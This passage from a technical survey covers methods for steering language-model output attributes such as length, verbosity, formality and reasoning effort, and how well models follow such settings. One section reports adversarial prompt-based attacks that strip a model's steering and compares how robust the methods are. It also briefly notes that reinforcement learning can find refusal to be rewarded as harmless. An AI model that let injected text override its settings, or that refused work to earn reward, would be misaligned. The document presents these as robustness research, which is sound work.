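DPO has the same problem, but no separate reward model to repair. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that preferred answers in HH-RLHF were on average 5% longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens versus 75.7). After DPO on this data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the dataset.

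Their correction subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right].$$

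The term $+\alpha|y_w|$ discourages length. A longer preferred answer makes the bracket larger, so the model changes less, as if it had already partly learned the pair. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, a pair has a weight of 0.73 if the preferred answer is shorter and 0.27 if it is longer, so the model learns 2.7 times as much when the shorter answer is preferred. Without the correction, both weights would be 0.5.

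With the correction, the average length stayed much closer to that of the SFT model. GPT-4 judged the answers about as good as those from standard DPO with the same $\beta$, even though it tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues report that, at equal length, win rates were up to 20% higher than with standard DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. That setting kept answers short by keeping the whole model close to the reference, so the model also learned less about quality.

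Later methods make similar corrections inside the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. SamPO, described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, samples tokens from the two answers so that the longer one doesn't count for more just because of its length.

These corrections remove a bias, but they don't give users a choice. The developer picks $\alpha$, and everyone gets the resulting length.

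### Counting words and judging detail

A length setting can refer to several properties that people easily confuse, such as word count, informativeness and verbosity. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer is "Seven minutes." A second uses 27 words to praise the question, repeat it and give the same figure. A third also uses 27 words, but gives times for a soft and a firm yolk and adds a minute for eggs from the fridge. Only the third is more informative than the first, and in everyday language the second is the verbose one.

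*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead defines verbosity as the amount of detail in an answer, so the third answer should score higher than the second. About 200 annotators in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for verbosity and, separately, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. They scored each answer by itself instead of choosing between two. An annotator could therefore record that an answer was very detailed but not very helpful, which a preference label can't show.

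Across the dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity and 0.85 with correctness. Even with the low correlation between helpfulness and verbosity, people often have to choose between a more helpful answer and a more concise one. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell to 0.06, and the correlation between helpfulness and actual length was 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the later annotators less. The answers had also become more verbose, with the average score rising from 1.5 to 2.0, so fewer were so terse that more detail would obviously have helped.

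Users can ask a SteerLM model for high helpfulness and low verbosity because the two have separate scores. When the HelpSteer team raised the verbosity setting on Llama 2 70B, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. The setting therefore controls length, but the demonstration doesn't show whether the additional 700 characters contained detail or padding, and it gives no helpfulness scores for the shorter answers.

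The setting also affected quality. With every HelpSteer attribute set to its maximum, the model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench and its responses averaged 1,193 characters. A version trained without the verbosity scores got 7.07 and averaged 1,022 characters. Its responses were only a seventh shorter, presumably because the model had also learned to write more when asked for complexity or helpfulness.

### Preference directions

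A user who wants conciseness needs to give verbosity a negative weight, but the weights in an ordinary preference vector can't be negative. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, allow this in a method called Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). A setting is a direction $v = (v_1, v_2)$ with length one, and the reward is

$$R = v_1\, r_{\mathrm{helpful}} + v_2\, r_{\mathrm{verbose}}, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1.$$

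Only the direction of the weight vector matters, because doubling both weights doubles every total and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The weights can't always be scaled to sum to one, as ordinary preference vectors are, because weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero.

Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* from 0 to 100. The long one gets 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and the short one gets 60 and 30:

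| Direction (helpful, verbose) | Long summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.8, −0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.71, −0.71 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The short summary scores highest once the direction passes about (0.95, −0.32). Users can request an unattainable combination of scores with SteerLM's target scores, but not with a direction or other weights.

Wang and colleagues trained DPA only on directions between the first and last rows of the table. They saw no need to reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness already increases it. The most helpful setting is therefore also the most detailed, and no direction is available to users who want even more background.

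DPA trains the model by rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which replaces reinforcement learning with repeated selection and SFT. For each prompt, the program draws five directions and puts each one in the system message. The current model writes 16 answers per direction, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest $R$. If $R$ followed a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. SFT on the selected answers then trains the model to write such answers at the first attempt.

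At first, no model could respond to directions, so a SteerLM model generated the first answers, 80 per prompt. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds on Mistral-7B, each taking about 60 GPU hours. They restarted from the same SFT model for each round and alternated between two halves of the prompts so that no model generated answers to prompts it had trained on.

Wang and colleagues tested ten directions on 2,000 prompts. After every round, DPA offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM, the SFT model, and Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same SFT model. Each round also improved on the one before. But these scores came from the reward model that had selected the training answers. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, DPA still did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between GPT-4 Turbo's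 preferences and those of their reward model.

### Training on word limits

A user can request fewer words with a direction such as (0.8, −0.6), but can't use it to set a specific limit, such as 100 words to fit a text box. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) states the limit in a sentence in the prompt and builds preference pairs to train a model to follow it.

They start with an ordinary preference pair whose answers differ by at least 10 words. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the other has 80. The pair yields two new training examples:

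- With a limit of 210 words, both answers fit, so the 200-word answer still wins.
- With a limit drawn at random between 80 and 200, say 120, the 200-word answer is too long, so the 80-word answer wins.

If the preferred answer is shorter, it stays preferred under both kinds of limit. The method, LIFT-DPO, trains on these examples and the original pairs. Like CPO, it gives the same two answers opposite labels under different settings, but it needs only a word counter, not a reward model.

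Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 Open Assistant pairs to make 5,954 examples with length limits. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 of the original pairs, so their rule should have reversed 1,894 labels, but they report 1,083.

The test used 802 AlpacaEval prompts with added length limits. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer to that prompt from three strong models, and the tested model's answer was compared with that same answer. An answer over the limit lost automatically. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, with average answer lengths on the same kinds of prompt with and without a limit. R-DPO is Park and colleagues' correction, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

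| Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Words with a limit | Words without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 | 211 |
| R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 | 187 |
| LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 | 220 |

The length limits had almost no effect on the DPO model's answers. R-DPO wrote shorter answers whether or not there was a limit, so it exceeded fewer of them. Only LIFT-DPO shortened its answers substantially when the prompt included a limit and still wrote full-length answers otherwise. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to a tenth of their original length, which put most of them under 50 words, the DPO model exceeded almost all of them, while LIFT-DPO exceeded fewer than 10%.

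Commercial models of the time also needed this training. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 49.3% of the limits and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, exceeded only 7.0%, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily obey limits better. These models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

A model can obey a word limit and still give a useless answer. When asked for help with handwriting in at most 20 words, the LIFT model said in 12 words that it would be happy to help, but gave no advice. With a limit of 80, it gave 70 words of tips. The training also covers only upper limits in one fixed wording, so it doesn't teach a model to follow instructions such as "write at least 500 words".

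### Reasoning effort in products

Developers of commercial models also steer response length with prompts. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 system message for Claude 3 asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex, open-ended ones. The researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning and the answer can differ greatly in length. A competition problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning and end in a single number, while a bedtime story may need no reasoning but run to a thousand words. A user who wants long reasoning and a short answer therefore can't ask for both with a single length setting.

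OpenAI's gpt-oss models, two open models released in August 2025, use special tokens to put the reasoning and the answer for the user in separate channels. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three reasoning levels, which a developer selects by writing a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message. This line looks like a hand-written prompt but works as a control token, because OpenAI trained the models on a fixed set of levels.

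OpenAI discloses very little about that training. The model card says that a higher level makes the reasoning longer on average, and that the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It doesn't give the reward, the data or any target length for the levels. OpenAI may have used SFT on reasoning of different lengths, or a reward that penalizes each token more at the low level.

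The effect on accuracy depends on the task. These are the scores of the larger model without tools:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus, health conversations | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

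On most tasks, accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the combined length of reasoning and answer doubles, so each further gain requires more additional text than the last. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the benefit of higher reasoning effort similarly depended on question difficulty within one test. On the third of questions that people found hardest, the smaller gpt-oss model answered 69.2% correctly at high effort and 53.8% at low effort. On the easiest third, high effort gave no significant advantage.

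Long reasoning is not a sign that an answer is right. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, both gpt-oss models did better at high reasoning effort than at medium, the default. But they used more tokens on questions they got wrong than on ones they got right, probably in part because the questions they got wrong were harder.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) says the levels change the length budget for reasoning, but no level corresponds to a fixed number of tokens, so a developer can't use the level alone to fix the cost per question. The smaller model used over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem at high effort. On questions that test for social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) measured an average of 86 tokens for the larger model at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where at least half of its answers came with no reasoning.

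Other developers now offer similar settings with different scales. Of the 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), six let the user set the effort. DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 have levels called "high" and "max", while Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts a number such as 0.70 or 0.99. "High" is the top level in gpt-oss but the lower of the two tested in DeepSeek V4, so users can't simply copy a setting that suits one model to another.

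## Whether the model follows the setting

A model may respond to a setting without giving users what they asked for. Four tests separate the ways in which it can fail:

- Direction: if the user asks for more of an attribute, does the answer have more of it?
- Level: does the attribute reach the requested amount?
- Side effects: do the other attributes stay where the user wanted them?
- Conflict: does the setting still hold when other text in the input pulls against it?

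Suppose a tenant wants an email to the landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant tries three levels of formality, from 1 to 5, and each time asks for about 100 words that a seventh-grader could read. The model produces these emails:

| Requested formality | Measured formality | School grade needed to read it | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 6 | 90 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8 | 120 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 12 | 180 |

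The model passes the first test, because each higher request produces a more formal email. It fails the second, because the emails miss the requested level by 1.0 on average, and raising the request by 4 points raises the result by only 1.2. It also fails the third, because the most formal email is twice as long as the least formal one and takes six more years of schooling to read. The table doesn't cover the fourth test. To run it, the tenant could paste in a chat full of slang and see whether formality 5 still gives 3.8.

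### What a Pareto front leaves out

Many of the methods described so far were compared by hypervolume, a measure that doesn't depend on which setting produced which scores. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) makes this objection for reinforcement learning agents in general and proposes measures based on rank correlation instead.

Settings that work badly also don't lower hypervolume. In the earlier example, settings A, B and C had a hypervolume of 0.55, and adding the inferior setting D didn't change it. If a model had eleven settings, three that performed like A, B and C and eight that all performed like D, its hypervolume would still be 0.55, even though most of its settings gave inferior results.

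*Bone Soups* (2025), which introduced the merging method that Lee and colleagues compared with MAESTRO, reports a separate controllability score. The score is the fraction of pairs of settings for which the rewards are in the same order as the weights on every attribute. With two attributes, a pair counts only if moving weight from conciseness to completeness raises the completeness reward and lowers the conciseness reward. A model with five settings that gets one of the ten pairs wrong scores 0.9. The score detects swapped settings but, like Kendall's tau, tests only the direction of change.

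### Rewriting a text to order

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured level and side effects separately. They asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries, and scored four attributes with fixed formulas:

- reading difficulty, from the length of words and sentences
- formality, from the mix of parts of speech
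- variety of vocabulary
- length in words

Each attribute was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the range found in ordinary texts. The test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keep the fourth the same. The prompt described the changes in words, using "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5, and the scoring used the same coarse steps. Goals were spread evenly, so "more formal but shorter" counted as much as the more common "more formal and longer".

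Write $z_0$ for the source text's scores, $z^*$ for the requested ones and $\hat z$ for those of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^*-z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}.$$

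Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with the same formality. The rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, out of a total movement of 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.71.

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score of the models tested, at 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452 and GPT-4.1's was 0.429, while choosing levels at random gave 0.770. Larger models were better at reaching the requested level, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so how large these errors are in current models is uncertain.

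Some miscalibration is unavoidable, because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount. The side effects had a clearer pattern. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when it had to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to change them in opposite directions. Difficult texts are often formal, but the two formulas measure different things, and a casual text can still be hard to read if its sentences are long and rambling. Chang and colleagues assumed that every goal was attainable, so part of the error may come from goals that weren't.

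More careful prompts didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, explaining how to make each change and dropping the instruction to leave everything else alone lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error worked better. With four samples, the 8B model's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one sample. The model can therefore write texts that fit the setting better, but it seldom does. Each further doubling of the number of samples lowered the error by at most 0.031.

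Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning on a simpler task, with only difficulty and formality and a request to change one of them. These are averages over 1,024 requests with new source texts:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 samples, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
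| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's low side-effect score is misleading because the model copied the source text word for word in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. Training on the whole error ended the copying and brought the rewrites much closer to the requested level, while side effects stayed about the same.

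The trained model also handled requests to change both attributes, which its training had not included. Before training, side effects were worse for requests to change the attributes in opposite directions (0.330) than in the same direction (0.216). After training, the scores were 0.317 for opposite directions and 0.322 for the same direction. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as evidence that the model had learned to control the attributes independently, but the gap shrank mostly because side effects got worse for same-direction requests.

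### Opposites, exact wording and sliders

A model tested at only one end of a scale can appear to follow the setting when it is writing as it would by default. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) prompted nine models for opposite styles. On its combined score, out of 100, prompts for formal text averaged 99.2 and prompts for informal text 41.5. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning scored 95.0, and prompts for no reasoning 76.3. Instruction-tuned models already tend to write formally, so the high score for formal text is little evidence that they followed the prompt.

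Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the request was. At the first level, a request might be for more redundancy. At the second, it said how to achieve this, by rephrasing each statement. At the third, it required the characters "(i.e.," in the answer. A judge scored how well answers fitted the request, addressed the question and read as fluent text, and the combined score ran from 0 to 4. These are the results for personality traits with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

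| Method | General trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Shifting activations by an average difference | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Shifting activations in a trained direction | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Shifting the model's internal activations worked as well as a prompt for a general trait but much worse for producing particular words, presumably because a single shift changes the style of a whole answer without specifying a phrase. The models were small ones from 2024. The levels also don't measure degree. Requiring a phrase is more specific than asking for redundancy, but it doesn't set how redundant the answer should be.

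*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that turns a word such as "funny" in the user's prompt into a slider, so the user can set how funny the text should be. Changing the probabilities of the next token directly gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing the slider's value into the prompt as a number. The interface also highlights the passages that each slider influenced, so the user can spot side effects. In a study, 12 participants came closer to a target style with the sliders than with prompts alone.

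Steering can also have side effects on attributes that have no slider. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts, with separate measures for language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability. In the email example, the evaluator would also check whether the more formal email was still correct about when the boiler broke.

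### When the text pulls the other way

Commercial models have become fairly good at handling conflicts between plain instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions of different priority. Compliance was about 80% to 99% for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the wording, and at least 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the benchmark used yes-or-no instructions rather than settings with a level.

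Whether a setting should override a user's request depends on who chose the setting. If a user's profile is set to "concise" and the same user then asks for every detail, the newer request should probably take priority. A company's limit on violent content should hold whatever the user types. This second kind of setting is a problem for developers because a normal language model receives the setting and the user's text in one stream.

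Castillo and colleagues explain the weakness with a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to work out the source from the text so far. Its probability for the next word $w$ is then an average over the two sources:

$$P(w) = P(\text{Reddit})\,P(w \mid \text{Reddit}) + P(\text{Wikipedia})\,P(w \mid \text{Wikipedia}).$$

Every probability in the formula depends on the text so far. Suppose the next word is "awesome" 1% of the time on Reddit and practically never on Wikipedia. If the text so far makes Reddit 10% likely, the word has a probability of 0.1%. If a few chatty sentences raise the probability of Reddit to 90%, the word's probability rises to 0.9%. When the source is a separate input, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text, so chatty sentences can't change which source it uses. They can still change how likely each word is given that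 source.

### A channel that text cannot write to

Their model, Mancelle, has such an input. Like Korbak and colleagues, they labelled segments of the pretraining text, but with 844 signals instead of two. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into features that each respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3, discarded those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and merged similar ones.

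During training, the model received a random number of the most active signals for each segment, marked positive, and some inactive ones, marked negative. An encoder, a separate part of the network, processes these signals. The decoder, which writes the text, reads the encoder's output at every layer but can't alter it.

A model could learn to ignore the signals if the preceding text already told it what comes next. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces to continuations from elsewhere. For context $C$, next segment $Y$ and signals $F$, the most that the signals can lower the training loss on a segment is

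$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C,F) = I(Y;F \mid C),$$

the information they carry about the segment that the context doesn't. Splicing makes the context a worse guide and so increases the value of the signals. In a smaller version of the model, it raised steering at full strength by about 12% without affecting fluency.

In use, Mancelle has to predict a segment's features from the text so far, because the segment doesn't exist yet. It feeds the prediction to its own encoder, which Castillo and colleagues call self-conditioning. To steer the model, a user supplies features for a concept, computed from example texts or a one-sentence description. The model blends these with its own prediction at a strength from 0, which leaves the prediction unchanged, to 6, which replaces it entirely.

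### Mancelle under attack

The main test used 100 concepts, each with ten unrelated instructions. With "loans and mortgages" at full strength, for instance, the model answered a question about the price of Kobe beef with a comparison to a high-interest corporate loan. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency.

Three kinds of attack then tried to remove the concept by adding material to the prompt while keeping the answer usable. In the first, a language model proposed text and kept what worked. In the second, reinforcement learning trained a model to write such text. The third optimised artificial tokens with access to the steered model's parameters. The attacks covered 50 of the concepts:

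| Model and method | Fluency | Concept, no attack | After proposed text | After trained attacker | After artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle 3B, features from examples | 0.97 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on prompts | 1.08 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on SteerLM-style scores | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
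| Qwen 2.5 3B, prompt | 1.57 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

An answer without steering scores about 0.3 on the concept, so both text attacks removed nearly all the effect of Qwen's prompt. The trained attacker undid 37 of the 39 concepts that Qwen had clearly expressed, but only 2 of the 37 that Mancelle had. However, Qwen's answers were much more fluent than Mancelle's, and Qwen had far more training.

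The third row is the hardest comparison for Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an older open model of similar size, on the same 361,000 steered conversations that Mancelle had seen, with the concept written into the prompt. The fine-tuned Pythia expressed concepts more strongly than Mancelle, with slightly better fluency, and stayed ahead after the first attack. Mancelle led only against the two stronger attacks. Castillo and colleagues point out that this version of Pythia got its instructions in the same form in training and testing, while Mancelle had to work with features computed in a new way. Even so, a developer who worries mainly about ordinary conflicting text might do as well with fine-tuning, which is far cheaper than a new pretraining run.

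Pythia and Mancelle also differ in their pretraining data. For a closer match, Castillo and colleagues trained a Mancelle with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data:

| Model and method | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle 400M, features from examples | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary model, prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary model, adapter trained for each concept | 0.93 | 0.98 |
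| Ordinary model, shifted activations | 1.43 | 0.05 |

Shifting activations came close on the concept but destroyed the text. After the attacks, Mancelle still scored 1.25 to 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the separate channel matters. But the ordinary model wasn't fine-tuned with concepts in the prompt, which is what made Pythia so strong, so the matched comparison leaves out the strongest alternative to Mancelle.

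Mancelle's steering protects only against attacks through the input. When an attacker could change the model's internal activations directly, the steering was about as easy to weaken as other methods. All the attacks ran at strength 6, where the features of the answer no longer depend on the text. At strength 3, half of the blend comes from the model's own prediction, which an attacker's text might influence.

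### The other three tests

Mancelle does less well on level. As the strength rises, the concept score of the 3B model goes up like this:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The first third of the scale has almost no effect, and the last two steps account for most of it. A developer could relabel the scale so that each step has a similar effect, but would have to check the new scale for each concept, because these results are averages across concepts.

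In one case, the setting had the opposite of its intended effect. When Castillo and colleagues described a concept in negative form, asking the model to avoid it, the answers contained more of it. The method that turns descriptions into features evidently captured the topic but not the negation. Reversing the features of the positive description did steer the model away from the concept.

Fluency and relevance fell only modestly as the steering strength rose, but the judge did not check whether answers were factually correct. One answer placed the production of Kobe beef in Argentina, and the nearly unsteered version also named Brazil, so the error probably comes from a weak model rather than from steering. The judge's scores are also rough. In a check on 150 answers, it gave the same concept score as a human annotator 60% of the time, although the annotators agreed with one another only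 54% of the time.

The channel may also reduce general ability. Mancelle 3B scored slightly below Pythia on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeating its training data nearly ten times. The small models suggest that repetition isn't the only cause. On the same tests, Mancelle 400M averaged 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221, with the same data and about as much training. An even smaller ordinary model with the same decoder as Mancelle scored 0.213. On MMLU, a four-choice test, Mancelle 400M got 20.8% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody knows yet whether the gap would shrink in a larger model, and models this small can't show how the channel would work with long reasoning or tools.

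Having 844 signals to combine reduces the problem of pre-committing but doesn't remove it, because the signals all come from one layer of one other model and mostly describe what a text is about. The test also favours these signals. Xu and colleagues note that the concepts in AxBench, the benchmark Castillo and colleagues used, were descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. A good score for "loans and mortgages" is therefore weak evidence that the same channel could deliver "Helpfulness:4" or an answer of moderate length. Castillo and colleagues also estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

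## Training or merging several models instead

Developers can train several models, each for a single preference vector, and let the user choose between them. These models receive no preference setting, so they can't follow one incorrectly. Developers can also combine a few specialised models to suit each user.

### One model per preference vector

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO in this way and called the method MODPO. For two attributes, it needs preference pairs judged on one of them and a reward model for the other. Let the pairs record which answer is more helpful, let $r_2$ be a reward model for harmlessness, and let the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to one. The loss is

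$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right].$$

The part with the logarithms comes from DPO, where it represents the reward gap between the two answers. Here that reward is the weighted total $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, but the labels compare the answers only on helpfulness, $r_1$. The last term, called the margin, therefore subtracts the part of the gap due to harmlessness. Dividing by $w_1$ puts the remainder on the scale of helpfulness, so it can be compared with the labels.

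In the wasps' nest example, the careful answer scored 4 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reckless answer scored 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the helpfulness gap of 1 means that 73% of them call the reckless answer more helpful. The loss is smallest when $\beta$ times the difference in log ratios, reckless minus careful, equals $w_1 \times 1 + w_2 \times (-2)$, where $w_1$ is the weight on helpfulness and $w_2$ the weight on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this is 0.4, so if $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the trained model prefers the reckless answer 55 to 1. With equal weights it is −0.5, and the model prefers the careful answer 148 to 1. CPO would reverse the label to get this result, whereas MODPO keeps the label and changes what the model learns from it.

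Developers train the reward model once, but they have to repeat the MODPO training for every preference vector. Zhou and colleagues report these GPU hours per language model:

| Task | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long answers to factual questions | 9.4 | 34.0 |

The six weights they used for the first task would therefore take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. In a test where two reward models simulated the human labels and no people judged the answers, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. It also beat those from two simpler uses of DPO, one that trained on both sets of pairs with weighted losses and one that averaged the parameters of two DPO models. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, and Zhou and colleagues think this may be because a model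 can easily discover that refusing is harmless.

### A minimum instead of a weight

Like every method that uses weights, MODPO can miss a moderate answer on the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the weights with thresholds. Its method, MOPO, maximises one primary attribute and requires each secondary attribute to reach a threshold, while a KL term keeps the model close to the reference model. MOPO learns from preference pairs without scores, so each threshold is a minimum for how often the model's answers would be preferred on that attribute.

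MOPO trains on a fixed dataset, so its estimate of how a new model would do on a secondary attribute is uncertain. It therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, which is the worst result for that attribute under any distribution close to the reference. The further the distribution is allowed to move from the reference, the more pessimistic the estimate becomes.

In the earlier variant of the wasps' nest example, the careful answer scored 3 on both attributes and no weights selected it. If the model has to pick one answer with a harmlessness of at least 3, the careful answer is the most helpful choice. But a threshold on the model's average harmlessness is weaker, because a model that gives the reckless answer two times in three and the referral otherwise also averages 3 for harmlessness, and averages 3.7 for helpfulness. Leaving aside the KL term, a developer who sets a minimum average would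 therefore get this mixture, although most of its answers are dangerous.

MOPO found Pareto-optimal models on synthetic tests. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that language models with 1.3 billion parameters also achieved better trade-offs than the competing methods, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* makes the same claim for models with several billion parameters. The thresholds are part of the training objective, so a user who wants a different minimum needs another model.

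### Averaging the parameters

With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four. Training a model for each soon becomes impractical. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one expert model per attribute and average the experts' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

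The developer can set the coefficients $\lambda_i$ to the user's weights, or try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on test prompts. The result is a single model of the usual size.

Neural networks aren't linear, so averaging two good models could produce a bad one. The method assumes that on every attribute, the merged model scores at least as high as the weighted average of the experts' scores. For example, if one expert scores 5 for helpfulness and the other scores 1, the model halfway between them should score at least 3. Rame and colleagues found that this assumption held when all the experts started from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. The assumption doesn't hold for models trained from scratch, and it has been proved only for simplified rewards.

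With LLaMA-7B, merging two experts came close to training many models on weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues scored each method by the area between its front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news summaries, merging scored 0.367 and training many models scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for training many models.

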